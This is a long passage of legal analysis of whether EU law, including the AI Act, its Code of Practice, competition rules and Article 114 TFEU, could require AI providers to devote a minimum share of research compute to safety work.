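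On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, including how many incidents had occurred and which were in Europe. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen said that both companies had reported incidents, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. The AI Office was still analysing the answers to its August requests, and she described investigations only as a possibility. By early December the Commission had announced no model evaluation, request for measures or binding commitment under these powers.

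The AI Office has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Christoph cites a Pour Demain report that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. A commitment to a safety share would add to the work, because someone would have to check the provider's compute records and decide which experiments counted as safety research. The AI Office might depend on insiders for this. It has opened a channel for whistleblowers, and insiders also revealed OpenAI's broken compute promise.

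## Whether a delegated or implementing act could impose a safety share

A minimum share has to be a general rule if it is to bind every provider of a model with systemic risk. The Commission can make general rules itself through delegated and implementing acts, but the current AI Act does not allow it to impose the specimen rule through either. It probably could use a delegated act to require providers to document some of the compute they use to make a particular model safe.

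### What the Commission may change by delegated act

Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires any law that lets the Commission adopt delegated acts to explicitly define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the delegation. The Commission therefore has no general power to improve the AI Act and needs a specific provision for each delegated act. The Act's chapter on general-purpose models contains four such provisions.

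| Provision | What the Commission may do |
|---|---|
| Article 51(3) | Amend the thresholds for the upper tier, including 10^25 operations, and supplement benchmarks and indicators |
| Article 52(4) | Specify and update the criteria in Annex XIII for placing a model in the upper tier |
| Article 53(5) | Set methods for measuring what providers must document, in particular training compute and energy use |
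| Article 53(6) | Amend Annexes XI and XII, which list what providers must document for authorities and for companies that build on their models |

None of these powers extends to Article 55, which contains the duties on systemic risk. Article 97, which governs all delegations under the Act, does not mention Article 55 either. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, rewrote the list in Article 97 without adding Article 55. It added two delegated powers, but neither concerns general-purpose models. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

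The Commission also reads its powers narrowly. In its FAQ, the European Commission (2025) states that generally only the legislative procedure can amend the Act, with exceptions that include the compute threshold.

The power in Article 51(3), one of the four, covers the classification of models, not the duties that follow from it. It requires the Commission to keep the thresholds in line with the state of the art (*Article 51*), and the Commission believes that it could also introduce additional ones. But if it created a new tier for models trained with more than 10^27 operations, their providers would still have only the duties in Article 55.

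The Commission might instead try to add a low safety budget to the criteria in Annex XIII, which it may specify and update under Article 52(4) (reproduced by Hannes Snellman). But those criteria describe a model and its reach, such as its size or number of users, not the company's research budget. The change would also achieve little, because a low budget would only put a provider in the upper tier, where the providers concerned already are.

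### Choices reserved for Parliament and Council

A broader delegation would not necessarily solve the problem, because Article 290 reserves the "essential elements of an area" for legislation. The Court of Justice explained what this means in *Parliament v Council* (C-355/10, 2012). The Council had used a power to supplement the EU's border code to adopt rules for sea patrols coordinated by Frontex, the EU's border agency. The rules allowed border guards to stop and search ships, seize them, and take the people on board to a country outside the EU.

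The Court annulled the rules for two reasons. Giving border guards such powers meant weighing conflicting interests, which is a political choice for the legislature. The powers could also interfere with fundamental rights so seriously that the legislature had to be involved. The case concerned an older type of delegation, but the Court has since applied the same reasoning to delegated acts.

The Court allowed Parliament to sue even though Parliament had not used its power to veto the rules before they took effect. This matters for the AI Act, under which a delegated act enters into force unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, a period that either can extend by another three. An unlawful safety share would remain unlawful even if neither objected.

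The specimen rule involves a political choice of this kind, because the AI Act leaves undecided how much control companies should give up over their research to make AI safer. The second reason is weaker here. Having to devote compute to safety restricts the freedom to conduct a business, but it is far less serious than being detained at sea. The European Commission's proposal for the amending law, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), lists that freedom among the rights the AI Act already restricts.

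If the Commission set a minimum share, it would be creating a new duty as well as choosing a figure, because the legislature has not required companies to spend a share of anything. The Commission could reply that Parliament and Council made the political choice when they required providers to mitigate systemic risks, and that a percentage only fills in the detail. This reply has some merit, because a figure is not essential just because it is expensive. For example, the Commission may change the threshold of 10^25 operations, which determines which companies have to bear the cost of Article 55. But the legislature set that threshold itself and stated what any update should achieve.

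*Dyson v Commission* (C-44/16 P, 2017) concerns a delegated act that the Commission had the power to adopt. An EU directive on energy labels required information about the energy that products consume "during use". The Commission, which had to work out the details for vacuum cleaners, chose to test them empty. Dyson, which makes bagless vacuum cleaners, objected that some machines perform worse as they fill with dust. The Court of Justice held that information about consumption during use was an essential element of the directive, so the Commission had to choose a test as close as possible to real conditions. In 2018 the lower court annulled the Commission's labelling rules.

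A delegated act imposing a safety share would therefore have to respect the choices already made in the AI Act. Parliament and Council based the duties in Article 55 on the risks of particular models and excluded much of the research done before release. A rule covering all of a company's research compute would disregard both choices.

The judgment would also matter if a future law introduced a safety share and the Commission had to define how to measure it. If the law required research that produces new knowledge, the Commission could not adopt a method that lets a company reach 20% by running routine monitoring software, much as it could not have vacuum cleaners tested empty.

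The third case, *Commission v Parliament and Council* (C-427/12, 2014), known as *Biocides*, concerns the choice between delegated and implementing acts. A law on biocidal products, such as disinfectants and insect repellents, required the Commission to use an implementing act to set the fees payable to the European Chemicals Agency. The Commission argued that the law should have provided for a delegated act.

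It lost. The Court explained that a delegated act adds rules within the framework of a law, while an implementing act gives further detail on what the law already contains, so that the law applies uniformly. Because the line is hard to draw, the legislature has some discretion, and the Court intervenes only if the choice is manifestly wrong. Here the law had already set the main principles for the fees, including that they should cover the agency's costs, so an implementing act was acceptable.

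Parliament and the Council could choose either a delegated or an implementing act for the details of a safety share. The Commission can use only the form they have chosen, and they have not chosen either one for a safety share.

These cases would allow a future law to leave some details of a safety share to the Commission. Parliament and Council would have to decide that providers must spend a minimum share, what it is a share of, and what it is for. They could set a range, say 10–25%, and let the Commission fix the exact figure according to criteria in the law. As methods change, the Commission could also update the list of research that qualifies. The Digital Omnibus contains an example of a limited delegation. It lets the Commission relax AI Act duties that duplicate those in other product-safety laws, but the Commission must identify the products and duties concerned and must not reduce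 the level of protection.

### The supervisory fee and the counting method

In September 2025 the General Court, the EU's lower court in Luxembourg, annulled Commission decisions setting supervisory fees for Meta and TikTok, because the method for calculating the fees was in the wrong type of act. Very large platforms pay this fee every year under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online services, to cover the Commission's costs of supervising them. Insurance Journal (2025) gives the fee as 0.05% of a company's annual worldwide net income, the maximum the DSA allows.

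The DSA requires the fee to be proportionate to a platform's average number of monthly users. The Commission must lay down the "detailed methodology" in a delegated act and then set each provider's fee in an implementing act.

In March 2023 the Commission adopted a delegated act with a fee formula. The number of users was one input, but the act did not explain how to count them. It named only three possible sources: the companies' own reports, information the authorities had requested, and any other information available to the Commission. That November, the Commission set the 2023 fees for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. Companies had counted their users in different ways, and some claimed confidentiality, so the Commission relied on data from two outside firms, SensorTower and Similarweb. It annexed its counting method to each decision.

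In *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025), the General Court of the European Union rejected TikTok's argument that the Commission should have used the companies' own figures. The court accepted that the Commission could doubt whether the companies' methods were consistent, and that a common method served transparency and equal treatment.

TikTok won because the Commission should have set out its method for counting users in the delegated act. The fee depends on the number of users, so the judges considered the method an "essential and indispensable element" of setting it. The Commission had instead annexed the method to the individual decisions, which let it avoid consulting national experts and gave Parliament and Council no chance to object. The judges rejected its argument that the annex merely explained its reasoning, because they saw a general document meant for all providers. They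 also rejected its argument that a detailed method might need updating every year, because the DSA expressly asked for detail.

The General Court reached the same conclusion about Meta, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2025), a press release on both cases. Neither company got an immediate refund, as the duty to pay was not in doubt and repaying the money at once could have left the Commission without the means to supervise the platforms. The General Court therefore kept the decisions in effect for up to 12 months after its judgments became final, so that the Commission could put the method into a delegated act.

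"Essential" has a different meaning here than in Article 290. The counting method was essential for calculating the fee. If it had been an essential element of the DSA itself, the Commission could not have put it into a delegated act either.

A safety share would depend on its counting method in the same way. A provider with 60 units of research compute might use 6 for safety research and another 6 to monitor its models during training. Its safety share would be 10% if monitoring does not count and 20% if it does, which would comply with the specimen rule. If the law left this question to a delegated act, the Commission could not settle it in an annex to each fine.

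A formula for a payment needs a delegated act only if the law prescribes that form. The General Court relied on the wording of the DSA, and in *Biocides* the Court of Justice had accepted fees set by implementing act. The AI Act prescribes no form for a minimum share, because it gives the Commission no power to set one.

### What remains of the implementing powers in Article 56

The Commission's implementing powers under Article 291 are narrower than its delegated ones. In a 2014 case (C-65/13) about EURES, a European network of employment services, the Court of Justice held that an implementing act may not supplement or amend a law, even in its non-essential parts.

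Some of the AI Act's implementing powers over general-purpose models concern only procedure. A Portuguese government overview, *Secondary Legislation / Implementing Acts*, lists the rules on how the Commission evaluates models and imposes fines. Article 56, on codes of practice, originally contained two powers that went beyond procedure.

The AI Act's original wording, as reproduced by SpringLex, allowed the Commission to approve a code of practice and "give it a general validity within the Union". The Act did not explain whether this would bind companies that had not signed the code. If it did, the Commission could have turned a voluntary commitment into something close to a law, but it could have imposed a minimum safety share this way only if the code already contained one.

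The Digital Omnibus removed the Commission's power to formally approve codes of practice. Parliament and Council reasoned in a recital that codes do not need formal approval because they have "limited legal effect" and do not create a presumption that a provider complies with the Act. The Commission now only assesses whether a code is adequate, taking utmost account of the AI Board's opinion, and publishes the result.

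The Omnibus did not amend the other power, in Article 56(9). The amended text of Article 56, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 56*, still allows the Commission to adopt common rules for implementing Articles 53 and 55 if a code could not be finalised by 2 August 2025 or if the AI Office considers the code inadequate. Neither condition is currently met, because the Code of Practice was ready in July 2025 and the Commission found it adequate.

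It is unclear whether the AI Office could still reverse its assessment of the Code. If the date in paragraph 9 applies to both conditions, the Commission's power has expired. If it applies only to the first, the Commission could act whenever the AI Office found the Code inadequate. The second reading is more convincing, because Article 56 requires the Commission to keep evaluating whether codes achieve their objectives, and a finding of failure would have little point if it had no consequences. A series of serious incidents could therefore still lead to binding common rules.

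For such rules, the Commission would have to use the examination procedure, in which a committee of national representatives votes on its draft and can block it by qualified majority. Parliament, the EU's only directly elected institution, could neither vote on the safety share nor veto it, which is another reason to expect judges to review it strictly.

The common rules could only implement existing duties. They could cover the measures for assessing and managing systemic risks, which Article 56 requires to be "proportionate to the risks". The Commission could list the dangerous capabilities that providers must test for, or specify how much effort testers must make to bring out a model's full abilities. It could perhaps also require providers to devote resources to risk management in proportion to their models' risks, which is close to the risk-proportionate duty among the alternatives to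 the specimen rule. A flat 20% share would not be proportionate to the risks, because it ignores how dangerous a provider's models are.

The best precedent for a bolder approach is *Fenix International* (C-695/20, 2023), which concerned the operator of the subscription website OnlyFans. An implementing rule of the Council presumed that online platforms were the sellers of services supplied through them, so the operator owed value-added tax on everything subscribers paid, not just on its own cut. The Court of Justice upheld the rule because it merely clarified an existing provision on intermediaries in the EU's tax directive. An implementing act can therefore cost a company a lot of money, but Article 55 contains no spending duty for the Commission to clarify, so the precedent would probably not justify a safety share.

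### Requiring providers to document safety compute

The disclosure duty has better prospects, because the AI Act already requires technical documentation and lets the Commission change its content. The European Parliament and Council's *Annex XI* (2024) requires this documentation to include the computational resources used to train the model, the training time, and the known or estimated energy consumption. Providers of models with systemic risk must also describe in detail how they evaluated the model and what they found.

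Under Article 53(6), the Commission could add an item on compute used for safety to the required documentation, but how much it could ask for depends on the documentation's purpose. The European Commission's *Article 53*, in the consolidated text of July 2026, requires "technical documentation of the model", including its training, its testing and the results of its evaluation. The compute a provider used to test a particular model for dangerous capabilities, or to train it to refuse harmful requests, fits this description well, but a company's total research budget does not, because most of it is unrelated to that model.

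The Commission may amend the annex only "in light of evolving technological developments", so a political wish to know what companies spend on safety would not be enough. But the Commission could point out that safety work can now use a substantial amount of compute, as OpenAI's safeguards of August 2026 do. Parliament and Council may not have foreseen, when they wrote the annex, that the compute used for a model's safeguards would become a significant technical fact about the model.

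The new item would fit best in the part of the annex on models with systemic risk. The list for all providers requires information only "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model" (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 11 Technical Documentation Referred to in Article 53(1), Point (a)*), so a provider could argue that it need not report the figure.

The Commission would also need a method for counting safety compute, or the figures would not be comparable. Article 53(5) allows it to set measurement methods by delegated act. The provision lists training compute and energy "in particular", which leaves room to add safety compute. After the fee judgments, the Commission would be wise to use a delegated act, not a template or guidelines, because Article 53(5), like the DSA, assigns the method to such an act.

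Such a disclosure duty would be easier to enforce than a minimum safety share read into Article 55. A developer that left the item out would breach Article 53, and the Commission can directly request compliance with that article.

But the figures would not show a company's safety share. Suppose a provider has 1,000 units of research compute a year and uses 300 to train a model, 30 to test the model and make it safer, and 40 for general safety research on small experimental models. Its safety share is 7%, but its documentation would show only the 300 and the 30. A second provider with the same total compute and the same documentation might spend 200 units on general safety research, which would bring its share to 23%. The AI Office could not tell from the documents which provider met the 20% minimum.

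The public would learn even less, because providers give this documentation to the AI Office and national authorities on request, and confidentiality rules protect any trade secrets in it. The senators who asked OpenAI about its 20% promise would not find the answer there. Parliament and the Council would have to change the law to make companies publish the safety share of their whole research budget.

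## What the Code of Practice says about safety resources and whether it could set a percentage

Companies that sign the July 2025 Code of Practice promise to give appropriate resources to managing systemic risk, but the Code sets no percentage. An earlier draft proposed that large providers devote 10% of their research hours to exploratory safety research, but the drafters dropped the figure less than three months later. A revised Code could bring back a percentage as a benchmark for its signatories, but it could not bind anyone else.

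### The final wording on resources

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets out its main commitment on resources in Measure 8.2 of the safety chapter. A signatory's management must oversee the allocation of resources to the people responsible for managing systemic risk. These resources include staff, money, computing power and access to information, and must be "appropriate for the systemic risks stemming from their models".

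These people are not necessarily researchers. Measure 8.1 lists four kinds of responsibility: overseeing risk management (typically a board committee), managing the risks (executives, such as the head of research), supporting and monitoring that work (for example, a chief risk officer) and checking that it is adequate (for example, internal auditors). A company could fund all of them well without employing anyone to study why its models behave as they do.

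The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, whether through established practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. A budget too small for that purpose is not suitable, but a provider does not have to spend more than is necessary. A provider that can keep its risks acceptable with 5% of its research compute therefore meets Measure 8.2, although it would breach the specimen rule. This makes the measure close to the risk-proportionate duty, the alternative that sets no figure.

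The most detailed provisions concern the teams that test models. Under Appendix 3.4, these teams must have enough compute to run long tests, run several at once and repeat them. They also need enough staff, and engineers who can find software bugs that make a model look less capable than it is. The appendix describes at least 20 working days as an appropriate period for most risks and test methods. Outside evaluators must also receive adequate resources. These resources are all for evaluating a particular model, which is only part of what a safety share is meant to fund.

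Measure 4.2 can do more than any of these provisions to make a signatory spend on safety research. It lets signatories proceed with a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, or foreseeably soon will not be, the signatory must first restrict or withhold the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risks again. If a provider has run out of known safeguards, the Code lets it choose between researching new ones and delaying the model.

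The chapter addresses research mainly in recital (f), one of the principles at its start. The recital states that the chapter should encourage providers to advance the state of the art in safety and security, for example with a method that removes a model's dangerous biological knowledge without making it much less useful for medicine. It also states that such precision takes more technical effort. However, none of the chapter's ten commitments imposes a general duty to do research.

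### What the AI Office could check

Signatories must give the AI Office a Model Report by the time they release a model, although the Office can allow a short delay. According to Samwald and colleagues, the report must describe the access and other resources that internal and external evaluation teams received. The AI Office could therefore notice that a company gave its testers three days and very little compute, and ask why the company considered that adequate.

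The AI Office would find Measure 8.2 harder to check. The Code requires each company to describe how it allocates responsibility for systemic risk, but not how much money or compute it allocates to that responsibility. Under Measure 10.1, signatories must keep track of the key decisions in their risk management and show them to the AI Office on request. The Office could use this to ask for the decision on a safety team's budget. If management had never discussed the budget, that would be good evidence of a breach of Measure 8.2. If management had discussed the budget and approved a small one, the Office would have to show that the amount was inappropriate for the risks, which would involve a technical dispute about each model.

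The public would see less, because signatories publish summaries of their reports only where necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. They may also remove sensitive commercial information, which could easily include a research budget.

### The percentages in the second draft

The second draft, of 19 December 2024, contained many "potential key performance indicators", numerical targets for judging whether a company had kept a commitment. Two of them used engineering hours to measure the effort a company puts into *elicitation*, which means drawing out everything a model can do, for example by giving it tools or further training. Without elicitation, a test may miss a dangerous ability.

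For the most serious risks, Indicator 10.4.1 set a target of spending 75% as many hours on elicitation as on the company's largest project outside safety. Indicator 10.4.2 set 33% for lower risks. It was unclear which hours the percentages applied to, because the commitment itself compared elicitation for safety tests with elicitation in other leading projects, while the indicators seemed to compare it with a whole project. If the largest project took 10,000 engineering hours, including 2,000 for elicitation, the 75% target could mean 1,500 hours or 7,500.

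Indicator 10.7.1 came much closer to a safety share. It measured the hours a company's own staff spent on exploratory safety research as a percentage of all research hours. The target was 10%, and zero for small and medium-sized companies and for providers that release only open-source models. Unlike the specimen rule, it counted working time instead of compute and included only exploratory safety research. But it applied to the company's research as a whole rather than to a single model, and Article 55 of the AI Act does not support that company-wide scope.

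*Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, a lobbying paper in the German Bundestag's register of interest groups, objected to committing providers to "a specific percentage of engineering hours". It argued that such percentages would lock in current risk assessment methods when companies should be developing better ones, including tools that automate adversarial testing. The paper does not name its author or the indicators it objects to, but its wording best fits 10.4.1 and 10.4.2.

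One good objection to counting hours is that automating safety research lowers a company's share. Suppose a company spends 20,000 of its 200,000 research hours on exploratory safety research and then automates half of that work. Its share drops from 10% to about 5%, even if the company finds more flaws than before. Measuring the share in compute would avoid this problem, because automated tests need more chips and fewer people, but a company could then raise its share by running inefficient tests.

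The paper also asked for less prescriptive security measures and an end to six-monthly reports, which it said would divert safety engineers to redundant paperwork. The drafters received 336 submissions on the second draft through their survey alone, and the published documents do not show whether this paper changed anything.

The third draft followed on 11 March 2025 (European Commission, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2025). It contained no performance indicators, and the drafters announced that the final Code would not have any either. Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, in *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), gave separate reasons for dropping the two kinds of percentage. Counting engineering hours seemed unsuited to the size and structure of many providers and "would not be sufficient either". They removed the 10% target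 for exploratory research because it was "vulnerable to specification gaming". A company could meet the letter of such a target while defeating its purpose, for example by relabelling ordinary product work as safety research.

The third draft removed the figures but kept a research duty and worded it more firmly. The final Code dropped the duty too.

| Subject | Second draft (December 2024) | Third draft (March 2025) | Final Code (July 2025) |
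|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | Targets of 75% and 33% of the hours of the largest non-safety project | State-of-the-art effort, proportionate to the risk | State-of-the-art effort that at least matches what relevant misusers could achieve |
| Exploratory safety research | Commitment with a target of 10% of research hours | Duty to advance the state of the art where necessary, with no figure | Encouragement in a recital |
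| Research on stronger security | Encouraged if a company expects state-level attackers | Required if a company foresees especially capable attackers | No separate duty |

The drafters' objection that the target could be gamed also applies to the specimen rule, since a share of compute depends just as much on what counts as safety research. They also stated a general policy of avoiding unnecessary proxy metrics, which are figures that stand in for what a regulator wants to know. But they did not claim that the AI Act prohibits percentages, and Article 56(4) expects codes of practice to include key performance indicators "as appropriate". The 10% target failed because of its regulatory design, and later drafters could try to repair it with a tighter definition of safety research and an outside audit.

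### Who signed and what signing means

Twenty-six companies signed the Code in the summer of 2025, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and included measures that went far beyond the AI Act. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the Commission's first list of signatories.

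The safety chapter affects fewer than 26 companies, because several signatories are small and have no model with systemic risk.

Signing the Code helps a company demonstrate compliance with the AI Act but is not conclusive proof, as Samwald and colleagues note in the chapter's objectives. The Commission has said it will trust signatories more and focus its supervision on whether they keep to the Code. It may also take their commitments into account when setting fines. Companies that show compliance in other ways can expect more requests for information.

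If the Code contained the specimen rule, a signatory that used only 12% of its research compute for safety would break its commitment under the Code, but that would not automatically be illegal. The AI Act's fines are for breaches of the Act, so the Commission would still have to prove that the company had failed to assess or mitigate a systemic risk. The company would lose its easiest way of showing compliance, though, and would have to defend its safety work on the merits.

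A company that had not signed the Code, such as Meta, would be in a similar position from the start. It could argue that its own methods keep its risks acceptable with a safety budget of 8%, and the Commission could not reject that argument merely because the Code set a minimum of 20%.

### Whether a revised Code could contain the specimen rule

The Commission expects a review of the Code at least every two years, so the first should come by the summer of 2027. The July 2026 amendments to the AI Act changed how the Commission assesses codes of practice but left the text of this one unchanged. A review could reopen the question of percentages, but the result would not automatically bind current signatories. Oliver and colleagues stated in the preamble to their draft that companies would need to sign any update. A provider that opposed a new safety percentage could therefore decline to sign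 the new version.

A code's purpose also limits its content. Under Article 56, codes contribute to the proper application of the AI Act, and their measures for managing systemic risk must be proportionate to the risks. A code can explain how to fulfil a duty in Article 55, but it cannot create a new one. Article 55 contains no duty to spend a share of all research compute on safety, so the drafters could not present the specimen rule as a requirement of the Act.

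Companies can promise more than the law requires. The AI Act requires codes to cover "at least" the duties in Articles 53 and 55, so a chapter of additional voluntary promises may be possible. These promises would have little legal effect, because a company could comply with the Act without them. They would also make the Code less attractive to sign.

A percentage would fit better as a benchmark. Measure 8.1 already works this way. It describes a particular division of responsibilities within a company, and a signatory that adopts it is presumed to have fulfilled the measure. Under a revised Measure 8.2, a signatory that spends at least 20% of its research compute on safety could be presumed to have allocated appropriate resources. A company that spends less could still comply by explaining why that is enough for its risks.

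The presumption would have to cover only resources. A provider that spent 25% on safety and then released a model with a known dangerous flaw would still breach Article 55. The benchmark would also need lower figures or exemptions for small companies, because Article 56(5) requires performance indicators to reflect differences in size and capacity. The second draft set a target of zero for small companies, which is one way to do this.

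This version would give every signatory a reason to calculate its safety share, which the AI Office can't count on now. Companies above the benchmark would report the figure to benefit from the presumption, and those below it would have to justify the gap. But the benchmark would no longer be a legal minimum.

### Challenging a percentage in court

A company or government that wanted a court to strike down such a benchmark could bring an action for annulment only against an act of an EU body that is meant to have legal effects. Independent experts drafted the Code, so the most likely target is the Commission's published assessment that the Code is adequate.

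*Belgium v Commission* (C-16/16 P, 2018) shows how difficult this would be. Belgium asked the EU courts to annul a Commission recommendation on protecting people who gamble online. The Court of Justice refused to consider the substance because the recommendation, which was worded mostly in non-mandatory terms, was not intended to be binding. The Court looks at an act's content as well as its title, so the Commission cannot avoid review by calling a binding rule a recommendation.

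A benchmark that lets companies justify a lower share would probably also count as non-binding. That could change if the Commission stated that it would treat any provider below 20% as violating the AI Act, whether or not the provider had signed the Code. Such a statement would look like a binding rule, which the Commission would have no power to adopt.

*FBF* (C-911/19, 2021) allowed non-binding guidelines to be challenged indirectly. The European Banking Authority, an EU agency, had issued guidelines on how banks should design and monitor products for ordinary customers. The French banking supervisor announced that it would apply them, and the French banking federation challenged this announcement in a national court. The Court of Justice confirmed that nobody could seek the annulment of non-binding guidelines directly, but held that it could review their validity when a national court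 referred the question. It examined closely whether the agency had stayed within the powers the legislature had given it, and found that it had.

AI developers could rarely use this route, because it starts in a national court and the Commission alone supervises providers of general-purpose models. Unlike the French banks, a provider of a systemic-risk model normally has no national supervisor to sue. It would usually have to wait for a Commission decision against it and then argue before the EU courts that the Commission had used the Code's percentage to demand more than Article 55 does. The courts would interpret Article 55 themselves and would not be bound by the Code's interpretation.

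A percentage in the Code could influence companies for years before any court considered it. This makes the Code attractive to a regulator, but a company that doubts the figure has no quick way to challenge it in court.

### Whether a common share would breach the cartel ban

Rivals that jointly commit to a safety share also have to consider competition law. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (not to be confused with Article 101 of the AI Act) prohibits companies from making agreements that restrict competition. Its examples include agreements to limit or control "technical development, or investment". Competitors that agreed to follow the specimen rule, which caps other research at four times safety research, would be limiting how fast each could improve its products.

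Under competition law, an agreed minimum raises less suspicion than an agreed maximum. In 2021 the Commission fined BMW and the Volkswagen group a total of EUR 875 million for colluding with Daimler over equipment that cleans diesel exhaust. Daimler avoided a fine by revealing the cartel. The carmakers had the technology to reduce harmful emissions below the legal limit but had agreed not to compete on doing so. AI developers would run a similar risk if they agreed that nobody needed to spend more than 20% on safety, or if they treated 20% as the normal figure and stopped competing to do better.

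An agreement can breach the cartel ban even if it serves a good cause and a government encouraged it. In *Beef Industry Development Society* (C-209/07, 2008), Ireland's main beef processors had arranged for some of them to leave the market, to cut the industry's processing capacity by about a quarter. The Court of Justice held that the arrangement had the object of restricting competition, even though a task force set up by the government had recommended reducing capacity. The companies could still argue for an exemption, but they had to prove that the arrangement's benefits justified one.

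The Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors are more favourable. They describe conditions under which common sustainability standards are unlikely to cause concern. Every competitor must be able to take part in developing the standard, nobody may be forced to join, and participants must remain free to go beyond it. Participants may exchange only the sensitive information necessary for the standard, and the standard must not significantly raise prices unless their combined market share is small. The guidelines define sustainability broadly enough to include human rights, but AI safety as a whole may not qualify.

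The Code's drafting process already meets several of these conditions. Independent experts wrote the text after public consultation, signing is voluntary, and companies send their reports to the AI Office, not to each other. A minimum share adopted in the same way would probably be lawful if it left each company free to spend more. The main risk would be that developers privately compare their research budgets or agree to slow down other work.

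The signatories could reduce the risk further by promising a fixed amount of safety research, such as 12 units a year, instead of a share, such as 20%. Unlike a share, a fixed amount would not limit a company's other research, but it would soon be out of date if the company's compute doubled every year.

A binding EU law would largely remove the cartel problem. In *Ladbroke Racing* (1997), the Court of Justice explained that the cartel ban covers only what companies do on their own initiative. If legislation required every provider to devote 20% of its research compute to safety, complying would not be an agreement between rivals. Companies could still compete by exceeding the minimum, and any private deal not to exceed it would remain illegal.

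## Whether new legislation could rest on the EU's internal-market power

Only a new law passed by the European Parliament and the Council could require every provider to spend a minimum share on safety research, and it would need a legal basis in the EU treaties. The best candidate is Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the AI Act's main legal basis. It would probably support the specimen rule as an amendment to the AI Act, although no member state is known to have or plan such a rule. The legal basis is weakest where the rule covers research with no link to a model sold in the EU. A levy to fund outside research would almost certainly need the consent of all 27 governments.

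### What Article 114 allows

Article 114 lets the Parliament and the Council harmonise national laws to establish or improve the internal market, in which goods, services, people and capital move freely between member states. The Council decides by qualified majority, normally at least 55% of member states representing at least 65% of the EU's population, so no single government has a veto.

The Court of Justice held in *Germany v Parliament and Council* (2000), better known as *Tobacco Advertising*, that the EU's internal-market power is not a general power to regulate the market. The case concerned a 1998 directive that banned nearly all tobacco advertising and sponsorship. Germany argued that the directive was really a health measure, and the treaty excluded any harmonisation of national health laws.

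The Court asked whether the ban genuinely improved the internal market by removing either obstacles to trade or appreciable distortions of competition. Differences between national laws and an abstract risk of obstacles are not enough. A law may prevent future obstacles, but only if they are likely and the law is designed to prevent them.

The directive failed this test. A ban limited to newspapers and magazines could have been lawful, because they cross borders and national restrictions on tobacco advertising were becoming stricter. But banning advertisements on posters, parasols and ashtrays did nothing to help trade in those products. Advertising agencies in permissive countries had an advantage, but the Court considered its effect on competition too remote. It contrasted this with differences in production costs, such as those that had led the EU to harmonise national programmes for reducing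 waste from the titanium dioxide industry.

### How national safety shares could disrupt the market

The simplest case for the specimen rule is that member states could create clear obstacles to trade if they set safety shares on their own. Suppose Germany required every provider selling there to devote 20% of its research compute to safety, while Spain required 15% of research staff. A provider could comply fully in Spain and still have to keep its model off the German market.

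If Germany applied the rule only to developers based there, it would distort competition instead. A German developer with 1,000 units of research compute would have 800 left for other research. A rival of the same size in a country without the rule could use 5% of its compute for safety and have 950 left, nearly a fifth more. This difference is closer to the cost differences in the titanium dioxide industry than to the remote advantages of advertising agencies. Developers might also move their research to another member state, as some sports events did because of national bans on tobacco sponsorship.

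A common EU share would prevent these problems only if it also limited what governments could demand. The 1998 tobacco directive let member states impose stricter rules and did not oblige them to admit products that met the common standard. The specimen rule could easily have the same flaw, because it sets a minimum. If France remained free to require 30%, it could shut out a model whose provider met the EU's 20%. The law would therefore need a clause forbidding member states to restrict a model because of its provider's research spending if the provider meets the EU minimum, though companies could still choose to spend more.

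The rule's safety purpose would not count against it. The Court of Justice accepted in *Tobacco Advertising* that health protection may be a decisive factor in a law that otherwise meets the conditions of Article 114. Article 114(3) also requires the Commission to base its proposals on a high level of protection where they concern health, safety, the environment or consumers.

The distortions of competition that matter under Article 114 come from differences between national laws. In *Tobacco Advertising*, the Court did not regard a restriction that applied equally to all companies in a country as a distortion of competition. A common argument for a safety share is that developers may neglect safety because each fears falling behind the others, and a shared minimum would ease that pressure. But if all developers face the same lack of rules, the race between them gives the EU no power under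 Article 114, even if it is dangerous.

### The missing national rules

The simple case assumes that member states would otherwise set different minimum shares for safety research, and this premise is weak. If no member state wants to set a minimum, there is no obstacle to trade for an EU law to prevent. On a strict reading of *Tobacco Advertising*, the internal-market power could not then support the law.

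The Court has since been satisfied with less evidence that national laws will diverge. In *Vodafone* (C-58/08, 2010), four mobile operators challenged an EU cap on the price of roaming calls, which customers make or receive on another provider's network. According to Solicitors Journal's *Keep on roaming*, they argued that the cap was not really a single-market measure.

The Court of Justice's press release *The Roaming Regulation is valid* (2010) explains why the mobile operators lost their challenge. Roaming calls cost an average of EUR 1.15 a minute, more than five times the cost of providing the wholesale service. Authorities and consumer groups across the EU had long complained, earlier attempts to lower prices had failed, and national governments were under pressure to act. The Court considered it likely that governments would cap retail prices in different ways without regulating the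 wholesale charges between operators, which could have distorted competition significantly.

*Philip Morris* (C-547/14, 2016) concerned an EU ban on cigarettes with a distinctive flavour such as menthol. The tobacco companies argued that national rules on menthol did not differ. The Court considered flavourings as a group because menthol and other flavours had similar effects on smoking, and national rules on that group already differed. It also found future differences foreseeable because guidelines under the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty recommended that governments prohibit or restrict flavourings but left them to choose how.

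Supporters of a minimum share for safety research could try the same approach by treating the minimum as one of many possible safety duties on AI developers. Member states might well disagree about such duties as a whole. But the AI Act already harmonises many of them, and a rule on research budgets differs more from a testing duty than menthol does from other tobacco flavours.

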